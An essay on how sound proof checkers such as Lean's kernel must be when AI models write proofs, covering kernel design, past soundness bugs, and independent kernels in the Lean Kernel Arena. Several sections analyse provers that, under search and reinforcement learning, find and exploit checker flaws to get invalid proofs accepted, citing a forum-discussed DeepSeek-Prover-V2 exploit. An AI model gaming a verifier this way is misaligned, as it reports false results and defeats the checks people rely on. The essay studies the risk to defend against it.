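# How sound a proof checker must be when AI systems write the proofs

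## What a proof checker does and why people trust it

A proof checker is a program that reads a proof in a formal language and decides whether each step follows the rules of a stated logic. It does not search for proofs, and its result does not depend on who or what wrote the proof. Mathematicians use such programs to check long arguments, and engineers use them to check that software or a chip design meets its specification. Most users run a checker as part of a proof assistant, a larger program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light, which helps them write formal proofs. The part of a proof assistant that does the final check is called the kernel.

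In 1967, the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began the project that produced the first proof checker. For most of the time since, the provers (whoever or whatever produces the proofs) have been people, or search programs that people wrote and steered. AI models now write formal proofs too. Whether a checker that worked well for the earlier provers is good enough for AI models depends on exactly what it guarantees. A small example shows most of what a checker guarantees.

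### One theorem, from source text to kernel

Take the statement that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. A Lean user can state and prove it as follows:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line contains the statement. The word `by` opens a list of tactics, which are small programs that build a proof. The tactic `intro h` assumes A ∧ B and names the assumption h. The last line supplies the required pair, which is the second half of h followed by the first.

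The kernel never reads this text. A component called the elaborator works out what each symbol refers to, runs the tactics and fills in whatever the user left out. The result is a term, an expression in Lean's core language:

```lean
fun (A B : Prop) (h : And A B) =>
  @And.intro B A (@And.right A B h) (@And.left A B h)
```

This term is a function that takes a proof h of "A and B" and returns a proof of "B and A". De Bruijn read "if … then" the same way in his own system. Dechesne and Nederpelt (2012), in *N.G. de Bruijn (1918–2012) and his Road to Automath*, trace this reading to what he had learned from the logician Arend Heyting, and add that Haskell Curry and William Howard had also found the correspondence between statements and types. On this reading, a statement is a type, a proof of it is an item of that type, and checking the proof means checking that the item has that type.

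The kernel works from the inside out. `And.right` applied to h gives a proof of B, and `And.left` gives a proof of A. `And.intro` combines these into a proof of "B and A". The whole function therefore has the type "A and B implies B and A". The kernel compares this type with the statement, and the two are the same. Each step matches one of the ordinary rules of logic that Gerhard Gentzen set down in 1934. Barendregt and Wiedijk fit his whole system for predicate logic into one small table in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*.

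The kernel can catch many errors made earlier in building a proof. Suppose a bug in a tactic left the two halves in their old order. The finished term would prove "A and B" instead of "B and A", and the kernel would reject it. The user would lose time, but no false theorem would get through. The same check would apply if a search program or an AI model had guessed the term at random.

The elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof. A mistake in translating the proof is harmless for the reason just given. But if an imported file had given the symbol ∧ another meaning, the kernel would check a proof of a different statement and report success. Lean's reference manual therefore describes the editor's double blue check mark as meaning that Lean has elaborated the statement according to the definitions in the file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof of the elaborated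 statement. The manual adds that the mark protects against accidental bugs in tactics. A tactic written to deceive is harder to guard against, because it is a program running on the user's machine and can do more than produce a bad term.

### Soundness, consistency and a proof of False

A checker is sound if it accepts only proofs that the rules of its logic allow. A logic is consistent if its rules and axioms do not prove a contradiction. A programming error can make a checker unsound even if its logic is consistent, and a sound checker for an inconsistent logic will correctly accept proofs of contradictions.

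Early versions of HOL, a proof assistant from Cambridge first meant for hardware verification, had a failure of the second kind. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon recalls that the first versions of its rules for introducing definitions seemed "obviously correct". Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones then independently noticed that a definition could make the logic inconsistent. The rule did not check that every type variable on the defining side also occurred in the type of the new name, so a user could prove the same constant equal to both true and false. Comparing the code with the written rule would not have revealed the error, because the programmers had implemented the rule they intended. The repair was easy, and Andrew Pitts later produced informal proofs that the corrected rules could not introduce an inconsistency.

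Such a flaw is serious because once a checker has accepted both a statement and its negation, it will accept a proof of any other statement.

1. P holds, because the checker has accepted it.
2. So "P or Q" holds, because its first half does.
3. So Q holds, because not-P rules out the first half.

Most proof assistants have a standard false statement, often written False, and a rule that derives any statement from it. If the checker accepts a proof of False, it can therefore be made to accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, of its negation, or of the claim that a certain program never crashes. People looking for bugs try to produce a proof of False because it is enough to show that the system is unsound or inconsistent, whatever theorem someone might later use the flaw to fake.

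In Lean and Rocq, False is an inductive type. An inductive type is a data type defined by listing its constructors, which are the permitted ways of building an item. The natural numbers have two constructors, zero and "successor of". The number 2 is the successor of the successor of zero, and every natural number must be built from these two constructors. Lists and trees work in the same way. False has no constructors, so there should be no way to build a proof of it. If a kernel accepts a badly formed inductive type, however, it can become possible to prove False.

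Inductive types also require the kernel to compute. Lean can prove 2 + 2 ≠ 5 with a single tactic, `decide`, which finds a procedure for settling the statement and runs it. If the answer is "true", it comes with a proof. To confirm such calculations, the kernel has to carry them out itself. This relies on a convention that Barendregt and Wiedijk call the Poincaré Principle, under which certain equations need no proof if an algorithm can check them. They concede that the principle makes it harder to keep the checker simple, but defend it because the basic steps of computation are themselves simple.

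An axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms and a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. Users mark an unfinished proof with the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean internally turns into an axiom. A theorem can have the blue check marks even when it depends on a lemma whose proof uses `sorry`, and the command reveals this. If the list includes any other nonstandard axiom, the theorem is only as trustworthy as that axiom.

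The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for an accepted proof to be trustworthy. It includes the logic, the axioms and the kernel, as well as the compiler, operating system and hardware that the kernel depends on. Users can enlarge it without really noticing. For example, Lean's `decide` has a faster variant that runs compiled code outside the kernel, so a proof that uses it also depends on the Lean compiler. Lean records that dependence as an additional axiom.

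### Two ways to build a checker

De Bruijn was motivated partly by working on a proof he could not picture. Dechesne and Nederpelt recount that he and a doctoral student were stuck on a lemma in topology. He took a large sheet of paper, wrote what they knew in the upper left corner and the goal in the lower right, and worked from both ends towards the middle. The form of the formulas determined nearly every step, and he completed the proof without needing to understand the concepts. He concluded that a computer could help with such work.

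De Bruijn's system, Automath, consists of a language for writing mathematics in full detail and a program that checks texts written in it. Its major test came in October 1975, when the program accepted a translation of an entire textbook, Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*. The translation ran to 13,433 lines, or about 500 pages, while the code of the checking program filled only a few pages. De Bruijn expected that people could verify so short a program far more easily than the proofs it checked.

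Henk Barendregt turned this into a general requirement in 1997 and named it the de Bruijn criterion. In a passage quoted in pqnelson's online notes, he asks that proof objects be public, that a reasonably simple checker be able to verify them, and that a person be able to verify the checker "by hand". If proof objects are public, anyone in doubt can write their own checker. *A Nice and Accurate Checker for the Mathematical Language Automath* is the manual for one such checker, a C program for two of the Automath languages. In *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (2007), Barendregt gave another reason for simplicity. People need a tool to verify long proofs, and someone must then verify that tool, so the chain of tools can end only with a simple one.

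Robin Milner arrived at a different design because his first proof checker needed too much memory. That checker, LCF, was built at Stanford in 1972. It stored every proof as a data structure, and the computers of the time could not hold large proofs. Milner decided that its successor in Edinburgh would keep only the theorems. Gordon compares the method to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps of a proof to make room for the later ones.

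Milner used the type system of a programming language, ML, to distinguish theorems from other formulas after their proofs are gone. He and his colleagues designed ML for the purpose. Theorems have their own data type, and only a few functions can create an item of that type, one for each axiom or rule of inference. For instance, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B", and it fails if given anything else. Users can write tactics of any length and complexity, but the ML type checker prevents that code from creating a theorem except through these functions.

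Paulson (2022) insists in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* that LCF is an alternative to the criterion and does not satisfy it. An LCF-style system issues no certificate that a second program could check, so a sceptic has to trust the kernel. Isabelle and HOL Light descend from LCF, while Rocq and Lean build proof terms of the kind shown above. The difference may be smaller in daily use. Andrej Bauer argued on his blog, Mathematics and Computation (2016), that nobody exchanges Coq's compiled files, which contain the proof certificates; people download the source scripts and compile them again. If he is right, most users of a system with stored proofs have in practice trusted that system's own kernel, and few have checked the proofs independently.

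Both designs reduce the amount of code that has to be right. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* reports that HOL Light's kernel has fewer than 500 lines. Neither design guarantees soundness, because one wrong inference function in an LCF kernel, or one error in a checker of proof terms, is enough to let a false theorem through.

### Is it a proof, and what does it prove?

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, asks what a reader should do when given computer files that are claimed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He separates the formal question of whether the files contain a derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can answer, from the informal question of whether the final formula expresses Fermat's Last Theorem. No machine can answer the second question, because it requires comparing the formula with a meaning that exists only in human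 understanding.

For the formal question, Pollack recommends a simple checker that the reader can understand from its source code. The reader need not understand the tactics or search methods that found the proof, since the checker checks only the finished derivation. This saves work only if the checker is shorter than the proofs. Pollack repeats a remark by J Moore, who helped write Nqthm, an automatic prover of the 1970s. Moore said that for years Nqthm's code was longer than all the proofs it had checked, so a sceptic would have had less to read by going through the proofs themselves.

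To answer the informal question, someone has to read the statement, any assumptions still open, and the definitions the statement uses, down to the lowest level. They can skip lemmas and definitions that serve only the proof. They also have to trust the program that displays all this, because a formula on the screen is a printed version of what the checker holds in memory.

Even a sound checker will accept a valid proof of a wrongly written statement. If someone formalising a theorem about prime numbers accidentally adds a condition that no number meets, the result is easy to prove but applies to no numbers. The kernel is right to accept the proof, so improving the kernel would not prevent this kind of mistake. Paulson considers wrong definitions and statements the most important worry once a proof has passed. He finds the problem less pressing in mathematics, where the definitions mostly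 exist already, than in applications such as computer security, where he has seen people formalise models dubiously, in ways that favoured the result they wanted.

Pollack was also answering a well-known 1979 argument by Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis. They held that mathematicians come to believe a proof through a social process of reading, retelling and reuse, and that a machine-checked proof can only be taken on faith. Pollack agreed about the social process but replied that independent checking extends it to formal proofs, because many people can run the same derivation through checkers they have examined themselves. De Bruijn was similarly unimpressed by systems that vouch for themselves. He wrote in *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance* that a storyteller who declares himself absolutely sure should not put our doubts to rest, and that we should prefer support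 from a different person.

### Why the arrangement suits AI output

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement, which Barendregt and Wiedijk call the basis of the whole field, but in any logic strong enough for ordinary mathematics, no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof. De Bruijn compared an automatic theorem prover to a professor, who does the harder work but may choose the topics, and a checker to a student, who has to digest whatever material is given.

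A checker that can always decide whether a proof is correct may not be able to decide quickly. Pollack points out that the calculations inside a proof may be far too long to carry out, so a usable proof has to spell out enough steps to keep the checker's work short. This has been manageable in practice. De Bruijn reports that, for Landau's book, the length of the formal text and the time needed to check it grew in proportion to the length of the original.

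Computer security researchers applied the same division of labour to programs from strangers. In proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a formal proof that it is safe to run, and the recipient checks the proof without having to trust the supplier. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* describes a version in which the logic, the definition of "safe" and the checker total fewer than 2,700 lines.

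Proof checking is well suited to proofs written by AI models. The model may be unreliable, its reasoning may be impossible to follow, and the proof may be too long for anyone to read. None of that matters if the statement is right and the checker is sound. But people who accept such a proof usually have no other reason to believe it, such as an author's reputation or an argument they have followed themselves, so they rely on the checker alone.

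## Why a large search needs a stronger checker than a human does

A checker can contain a flaw for years without misleading anyone, as long as nobody submits a proof that triggers it. The chance that someone will depends on how many proofs the checker receives and what they look like. An AI system can submit far more proofs than a person. If its developers also train it on the checker's verdicts, it becomes more likely to submit the kinds of proofs the checker has accepted before, valid or not.

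### The number of attempts

Let b be the probability that a single attempt hits a flaw, so that the checker accepts an invalid proof. The attempt misses the flaw with probability 1 − b. If attempts are independent, N of them all miss with probability (1 − b)^N, so the probability of at least one hit is:

```
1 − (1 − b)^N
```

Suppose b, the chance that a submitted proof hits the flaw, is 1 in 10 million. Someone who submits a thousand proofs has a 0.01% chance of hitting it at least once. A search that submits 100 million has a chance of more than 99.99%, and would hit it about ten times on average. To lower the search's risk to 0.01%, b would have to be about 1 in a trillion, which is 100,000 times lower.

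Attempt counts this high are realistic. The experiments in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 answers per problem from language models, and at that rate 10,000 problems would take 100 million attempts. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) describes training a model to write Lean proofs, using a batch size of 128 and 24 attempts per problem. If the batch size counts problems, each training step uses 3,072 attempts, and a thousand steps would have about a 26% chance of hitting the flaw.

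### What an accepted proof is worth

A search discards its failures and reports its successes, so its users need to know what share of the accepted proofs are spurious. If g is the probability that one attempt produces a genuine proof, that share is:

```
b / (b + g)
```

If b is 1 in 10 million and the prover gets a routine lemma right once in 100 attempts, about 1 accepted proof in 100,000 is spurious, a risk most users could ignore. With the same b, about 91% of accepted proofs are spurious for a hard theorem that the prover gets right once in 100 million attempts, because that many attempts would produce, on average, ten spurious proofs and one genuine one. If the statement is false, g is zero and every accepted proof is spurious. The checker is the same in all three cases, but its acceptance is the weakest evidence for very hard or open problems, where people would most like help from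 a large search.

This formula does not include N, so more attempts do not make an accepted proof more trustworthy, although they do make it more likely that the search finds something the checker accepts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed this for computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had language models write at least 200 programs for each task in one set, kept those that passed the usual tests, and ran those through a much larger set of hidden tests. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the usual tests but failed the hidden ones, and no amount of further sampling could correct this. When they also penalized each wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

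*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary mathematics problems. The study grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted one, then had human experts judge a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions that took two attempts, 35% of those that took three or four, and 49% of those that took five to eight. Two language models that judged the last group rejected only 24% and 13%, so a second check by either model would have missed at least half of the errors.

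Running the verifier again may not help either. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling on accuracy and gives an example in which 60% of wrong answers pass most calls to the verifier. In that example, using the majority verdict from many calls instead of the verdict from a single call lowers the best achievable accuracy from 56% to 50%. A proof checker normally gives the same verdict every time, so running it again on the same proof gives no new information.

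All these verifiers are much weaker than a proof checker. Stroebl and his co-authors class proof checkers as "oracle" verifiers, which never accept a wrong answer, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the verifier in mathematics as exact. If b is zero, the spurious share is zero however hard the theorem is, and the selection argument does not apply. The percentages measured for tests and answer-checkers therefore show how selection works, but they cannot be used to estimate b for Lean or Rocq.

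### What training adds

So far b has been fixed, but reinforcement learning can raise it. In this training, a model makes many attempts, a program assigns each a reward, and an update makes the rewarded kinds of attempt more likely. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* uses one reward for the right output format and another for whether Lean compiles the proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) adds rewards for individual tactics, also based on Lean's feedback. A proof that passes because of a flaw in Lean therefore earns the same reward as a genuine one.

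A simple model shows what can follow. Suppose the prover has two ways of working. One is honest proving, which the checker accepts 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.1. The other is an exploit that it always accepts, for a reward of 1. Let each training step multiply the weight of each method by e raised to its average reward. The odds of the exploit against honest proving then grow by a factor of e^(1 − 0.1) = e^0.9, or about 2.46, per step. If they start at one in a million, the exploit's share of all attempts develops like this:

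| Training steps | Odds of exploit to honest proving | Share of attempts using the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.00009 | 0.009% |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 15 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 20 | 66 | 98% |

The odds reach parity after ln(1,000,000) / 0.9 ≈ 15.4 steps, during the sixteenth. The exact number means little because it depends on how large a step the update takes. Its slow growth matters more. It increases only with the logarithm of the exploit's rarity, so starting odds of one in a trillion would delay parity only until the thirty-first step.

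How quickly the exploit catches up also depends on how hard the problems are. If the checker accepted honest attempts 90% of the time, the exploit would need 139 steps to catch up, and if it accepted all of them, the exploit would gain nothing. Many training methods strengthen this effect by comparing each reward with the average for the same problem. In a group of 24 attempts, a successful exploit scores 0.96 above the average if it is the only success, but 0.17 above if it is one of 20 successes.

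The model leaves out the wait before the prover first finds an exploit. It treats every method as if the prover tried it a little at each step, but a real training run can reward only attempts that the prover has actually made. At 3,072 attempts per step, a one-in-a-million exploit would turn up about once every 326 steps. More attempts per step therefore reveal the flaw sooner, and training then determines how quickly its use spreads. It can spread beyond one training run if developers add accepted proofs to the training data for the next prover. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on discovery by AI systems, describes how false results that get past a verifier can shape later output in this way, so that the system keeps repeating the same error.

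*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses a fuller version of this competition, and its result seems reassuring. As long as the verifier accepts correct answers at a higher rate than incorrect ones, incorrect answers die out, and the verifier's errors only slow the learning down. Incorrect answers take over if the verifier accepts them at the higher rate. In the paper's experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise, the switch between these outcomes occurred at the predicted point.

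By this standard, a checker that accepted one invalid proof in 10 million at random would be good enough for training, but software flaws are seldom random. A kernel that omits a necessary check omits it every time, so once a prover has learned to write invalid proofs that only that check would catch, the kernel will accept all of them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adjusting the reward for known error rates, which improved training in the paper's tests. But an adjustment based on an average error rate would be of little use against a flaw that one kind of proof always triggers.

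A model can exploit a flaw in its checker without intending to deceive anyone. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, a post on the Lean community's forum, GasStationManager (2025) argued that a model will find a flaw in its checker if it explores enough, and that training will reinforce the use of that flaw if it helps the model pass. Nothing in the usual set-up would alert the people running the training. The post followed a discussion on the forum of an exploit by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) also cites.

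### Why people seldom trigger the bugs

The better explanation for why human users have had so little trouble is that b is much lower for them, since b depends on the kinds of proof that a prover submits as well as on the checker. Their smaller number of attempts does not fully explain it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, counted more than 100,000 machine-checked theorems in Lean that people had proved. If those people ran the checker a hundred times per theorem, which is only a guess, they made 10 million attempts. With b at 1 in 10 million, they would have had a 63% chance of hitting the flaw.

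Human users mostly want to prove true theorems. They often have an argument on paper before they open the proof assistant, so g is high and a spurious proof would be useless to them. They also write ordinary terms, with definitions and inductive types like those in textbooks and existing libraries, and thousands of earlier users have used the parts of the kernel that handle these. The flaw in HOL's definition rule, for example, mattered only if someone wrote a definition with a type variable missing from one side.

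People also notice absurd results. If a tactic instantly closes a goal that should have taken a week, its user will want to know why, and a user who proves that 0 = 1 will report a bug. An automated search with no check for absurd results records a success and goes on to the next problem.

Some people do behave more like a search. Someone who badly wants a particular result and keeps changing the file until the checker accepts it also selects for flaws, but cannot make 100 million attempts. Jason Rute (2025), writing on the Lean forum, gave both a crank and an AI proof as examples of an adversarial situation, for which he thought Lean had no clear notion of correctness. An AI model that learned Lean from human files will probably start with human habits and a low b, but training on the checker's verdicts can shift it away from those habits.

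### Unreachable bugs, repeated attempts and repairs

For some bugs b is exactly zero, because the search has no way to reach them. The notes for Lean 4.32.1, published in July (Lean, 2026), describe a kernel bug that allowed a proof of False. Triggering it required a malicious metaprogram (code that runs while Lean is building a proof) running in the same process as the kernel. A prover could make a trillion attempts without triggering the bug if it can only choose tactics from a fixed list, or if its finished proofs go to a kernel running separately. In both cases, the formula 1 − (1 − b)^N correctly gives a risk of zero.

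Designers can therefore reduce b by restricting what a prover may submit, even before they find the bugs. A commenter on the online post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* blamed Lean's weakness against adversaries on a lack of effort by its developers, not on any fundamental difficulty. But which bugs a prover can reach depends on its abilities as well as the restrictions. A model that can write its own metaprograms can reach bugs that a tactic search cannot, and a more capable model may find a route that the designers overlooked.

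The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but a single model's attempts rarely are. The model may try the same failed idea thousands of times with small variations. If 100 million attempts consist of 100,000 groups of a thousand near-copies, the search has effectively made only 100,000 different attempts, and its chance of hitting the flaw falls from near certainty to about 1%. This correction applies to simple repeated sampling, but a search that learns from its results can build on a partial success, so its later attempts may be much more likely to hit a flaw than its early ones.

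Finally, b falls when developers repair a flaw. If a repair cuts b from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a billion, a search of 100 million attempts has about a 10% chance of hitting one of the remaining flaws. Rute, replying to GasStationManager, questioned the assumption that there will always be more bugs. He argued that a small amount of heavily inspected code, backed by other checkers and eventually by a formal proof about the kernel, would leave very little to exploit. GasStationManager answered that some users need to trust more than the kernel, such as the compiler used to run a verified program, and Rute agreed this was a fair worry.

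Developers can repair only the flaws they learn about. GasStationManager suggested mixing "canaries", statements already known to be false, into the training problems. Since g is zero for a false statement, any accepted proof of one reveals a flaw. In the simple model above, if 1% of the 3,072 attempts in each step were on canaries, developers could expect the checker to accept about two canary proofs by the twelfth step, when the exploit would still make up less than 5% of attempts.

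That estimate assumes the prover uses the exploit as readily on false statements as on true ones. Rute doubted this, because a language model may not seriously try to prove something blatantly false. GasStationManager also worried that if developers discard every model the canaries catch, they may be left with models that exploit flaws only on other problems.

### What guaranteed-safe AI requires of a verifier

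Some AI safety proposals would rely on a checker for much more than mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that safety-critical AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model would describe mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification would state which effects are acceptable. A verifier would establish that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

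Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and consider only the top three levels strong enough. Levels 1 to 7 are kinds of testing and automated search for failures. A level 8 verifier also searches, but comes with a formula for how much it has not covered after a given time. Level 9 requires a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure, and includes formal proofs, for which the limit is zero. Level 10 also requires the proof to be short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues accept level 9 for formal proofs because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, and people need to understand only that code. This is essentially de Bruijn's reasoning, applied to systems that could do great harm.

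Their objection to relying on test records also applies to proof checkers. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without needing help, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles under the same conditions. But the estimate may no longer hold if other drivers start behaving differently around such cars. Similarly, a checker's good record with human users is evidence about the sort of proofs humans write, and may not carry over to proofs written by AI systems. Testing could hardly establish the necessary failure rate anyway, since being 95% confident that b is below 1 in a trillion would take about 3 trillion representative attempts with no false acceptances.

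Dalrymple and colleagues also invoke Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They apply it to safety specifications, which they say may need to be highly accurate when the AI system is a strong optimiser or planner. Acceptance by a proof checker is likewise a measure of whether a valid proof exists, and it becomes a target when developers train on it. The paper outlines a training loop in which a prover learns from the proofs that a formal verifier has accepted. That verifier would come under optimization pressure (repeated search or training that favours whatever a checker accepts) well before anyone used it to certify a dangerous system.

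Tegmark and Omohundro are stricter and require formal verification to protect against anything that even a superintelligent adversary might do. In their scheme, AI systems may write both the code and the proof that it is safe, but not the proof checker. They point to a verifier for the proof language Metamath that has only 300 lines of Python and can check proofs in standard set theory. They also require the hardware that runs the checker to resist attack, ideally with a proof that it does.

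Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. This is true of valid proofs in a sound and consistent logic, but an adversary needs only one input that the checker wrongly accepts. They also expect malicious AI systems to find and exploit the weaknesses of anything that lacks a proof of safety. By that reasoning, people reading the checker's 300 lines carefully would not be enough, and the checker would need its own proof of safety.

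## The view that a small kernel and several independent checkers suffice

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, thinks people can rely on a kernel without first proving it correct. In a March 2026 post, *Who Watches the Provers?*, he argued that kernels are small and that anyone who distrusts one can write another. Once several exist, a bug in one is not enough to get a false theorem accepted, because all the others must accept the same proof too.

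De Moura compares Lean with Z3, an earlier program he helped write. Z3 is an SMT solver, which automatically decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar data can be true. Its trusted base is large because its users must trust the code that searches for an answer, which Lean's users do not have to do.

A second kernel helps less the more often it accepts the same invalid proofs as the first. Suppose each kernel wrongly accepts one submitted proof in 10 million, as in the earlier example, and their failures are independent. Both then accept the same invalid proof once in 100 trillion submissions, so a search that submits 100 million proofs has a one-in-a-million chance of getting an invalid one past both. But if 1% of the invalid proofs that get past the first kernel also get past the second, that chance rises to about 10%.

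A second kernel also changes what training can reinforce. If developers reward only proofs that both kernels accept, an exploit that works on only one gets no reward, so training does not reinforce it. Developers can instead train on one kernel and keep the other for the final check. A disagreement between the two suggests that one of them has a bug and, unlike a canary, can reveal the bug even when the statement is true.

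### How a proof leaves Lean

A second kernel has to read the proof without running Lean. A program called lean4export makes this possible. It takes the modules a user names, along with everything they depend on, and writes their definitions, theorems, axioms and inductive types to a text file in Lean's core language. The documentation of an early version, *A simple declaration exporter for Lean 4*, gives this example:

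```
1 #NS 0 Prod
0 #EV 0
1 #EJ 1 1 0
```

The first line assigns number 1 to the name `Prod`, Lean's type of pairs. The second assigns expression number 0 to the innermost variable in scope. The third builds expression number 1, which takes field 1 of expression 0, treated as a `Prod`. Fields are numbered from zero, so field 1 is the second half of the pair. Newer versions record the same kind of information in JSON, a common text format for data.

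These files are long. James Hanson reported in the Lean forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena* that a basic fact about addition, which has a one-line proof in Lean, takes up 572 lines once exported with the declarations it uses. The files contain no tactics or metaprograms, so nothing in them runs when a kernel reads them. In the same thread, Breitner (2026) calls this arrangement a "nice safe walled garden", in which a checker only has to decide whether a text file is good or bad.

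Chris Bailey, who wrote a second kernel called nanoda and a book about kernels, *Type Checking in Lean 4*, says that nobody has to trust lean4export either. If the exporter garbles a proof, the second kernel should reject it. If it exports a different theorem, the user can find out by having the second kernel print the statement it checked. Bailey warns that an adversary could still redefine something deep in the file where no referee will look, or use characters that look like familiar ones. This is Pollack's informal question again, and it remains unanswered even when several kernels accept the proof.

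### What the second kernel recomputes

The second kernel repeats the whole check, starting from the declarations on which everything else depends. Bailey's book describes the main steps:

1. For every declaration, the kernel checks that nothing else already has its name, that its stated type really is a type, and that this type contains no undefined variables.
2. For every definition and theorem, it works out the type of the given term and compares it with the stated type. This is the step the kernel took for `swap`.
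3. For every inductive type, it checks the constructors and the recursor. The recursor is the rule for defining functions on the type and proving things about it by induction.
4. If the file uses quotient types, Lean's built-in way of treating different items as equal, it checks that their basic operations have the correct types.

For `swap`, the kernel would also check the definition of "and" and the functions that take a pair apart, even though the official kernel has already accepted them.

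Bailey writes that building a Lean checker takes more than an afternoon but is "well within the realm of what is achievable for citizen scientists". Developers can start with a subset of Lean, for instance by leaving out the checks on inductive types, which are among the harder parts.

### Nanoda and the arithmetic bug of 2022

Nanoda is written in Rust, while Lean's official kernel is written in C++. De Moura puts nanoda at under 5,000 lines. According to its documentation, *nanoda lib*, users list the axioms they permit, and by default any other axiom in the file stops the check, even if no theorem uses it.

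The two kernels also differ in how they keep track of the variables a function introduces, which a kernel must do to check the function's body. The official kernel gives each variable a unique label, while nanoda numbers them by position, counting from the outermost. A mistake in how the official kernel handles these labels would therefore have no direct counterpart in nanoda.

Arithmetic is a clearer example. Adding large numbers represented as successors of zero would take far too long, so Lean's official kernel has an extension that stores numbers compactly and passes calculations on large ones to GMP, a widely used C library. If the fast calculation gives a different answer from Lean's definition of the operation, the kernel can accept a proof of False.

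De Moura's example is a 2022 bug in the Lean 4 kernel's arithmetic on large numbers. Nanoda, a separately written kernel, rejected the bad proof, which is good evidence that it did not share the bug. This is weaker evidence that anyone was using a separate kernel to catch such bugs in 2022, because Bailey (2024), in *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)*, announced only in January 2024 that nanoda was "now up to date with Lean 4".

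Release notes in the Lean Language Reference describe two similar problems. GMP versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean give unsound results in rare cases, and Lean's portable Linux releases had included version 6.1.2. Kernels that do not use GMP would catch those results. The other problem was in Lean's runtime, which kept a 32-bit count of the references to an object and did not guard against overflow. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, this could corrupt the official kernel's memory, and someone could have exploited that to prove False. Nanoda does not use Lean's runtime, so the bug did not affect it. Both problems were in code the kernel depends on, which a person reading the kernel's source would probably never open.

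Some kernels are less independent than others. Mario Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents its kernel as an independent reimplementation, but Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean kernels, calls it "not really an independent implementation". The site lists Lean4Lean as a direct descendant of the C++ kernel and says it probably shares some of that kernel's bugs. Carneiro argues that ordinary tests tend to miss soundness bugs because these usually occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

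Even fully separate kernels share Lean's logic. If that logic contained a mistake like the one in HOL's early rules for definitions, every kernel that implemented it correctly would accept the resulting contradiction.

### The Lean Kernel Arena

Joachim Breitner opened the Lean Kernel Arena for discussion in January 2026. It gives every kernel the same exported files and publishes the results. When de Moura wrote his post in March, the arena had seven kernels and 133 tests. By late November, it listed 36 entries and 277 tests. Kernels must reject 97 of the tests because they contain invalid proofs, and must accept another 150. The other 30 are corner cases where either answer is acceptable.

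One of the invalid files came from a bug in nanoda. An exported file includes the recursors that Lean generated and their computation rules. A kernel is supposed to rebuild those rules from the constructors and compare the two versions. According to Lean Kernel Arena, a kernel can mistakenly compare the file's rules with themselves instead, so any rule passes. Nanoda accepted a proof of False for this reason until Bailey fixed the bug. The official kernel rejected the file.

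A kernel can also decline a test. It does this by ending with exit code 2, while Lean Kernel Arena reserves code 1 for a rejection. This lets authors submit unfinished kernels without having them guess about features they do not support. Crashes and timeouts normally count as declined too, and declined tests do not count as errors. The ranking puts kernels with the fewest wrongly accepted proofs first, then those with the fewest wrongly rejected ones. These are five of the results from late November:

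| Kernel | Language | 97 invalid proofs | 150 valid proofs | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| official | C++ | 97 rejected | 150 accepted | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | Rust | 97 rejected | 148 accepted, 2 declined | 16.0 min |
| Lean4Lean | Lean | 97 rejected | 143 accepted, 7 rejected | 40.3 min |
| kiota | Rust | 95 rejected, 2 declined | 147 accepted, 3 declined | 36.8 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | Vow | 84 rejected, 2 accepted, 11 declined | 116 accepted, 1 rejected, 33 declined | not completed |

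Nanoda's perfect score on invalid proofs may include files on which it failed for some other reason, because Lean Kernel Arena cannot distinguish its rejections from its other failures and counts them all as rejections. For soundness, what matters is that nanoda accepted none of them. The last row is a better argument for having the tests. It shows that vow-lean-kernel accepted two invalid proofs, although its description on Lean Kernel Arena calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts".

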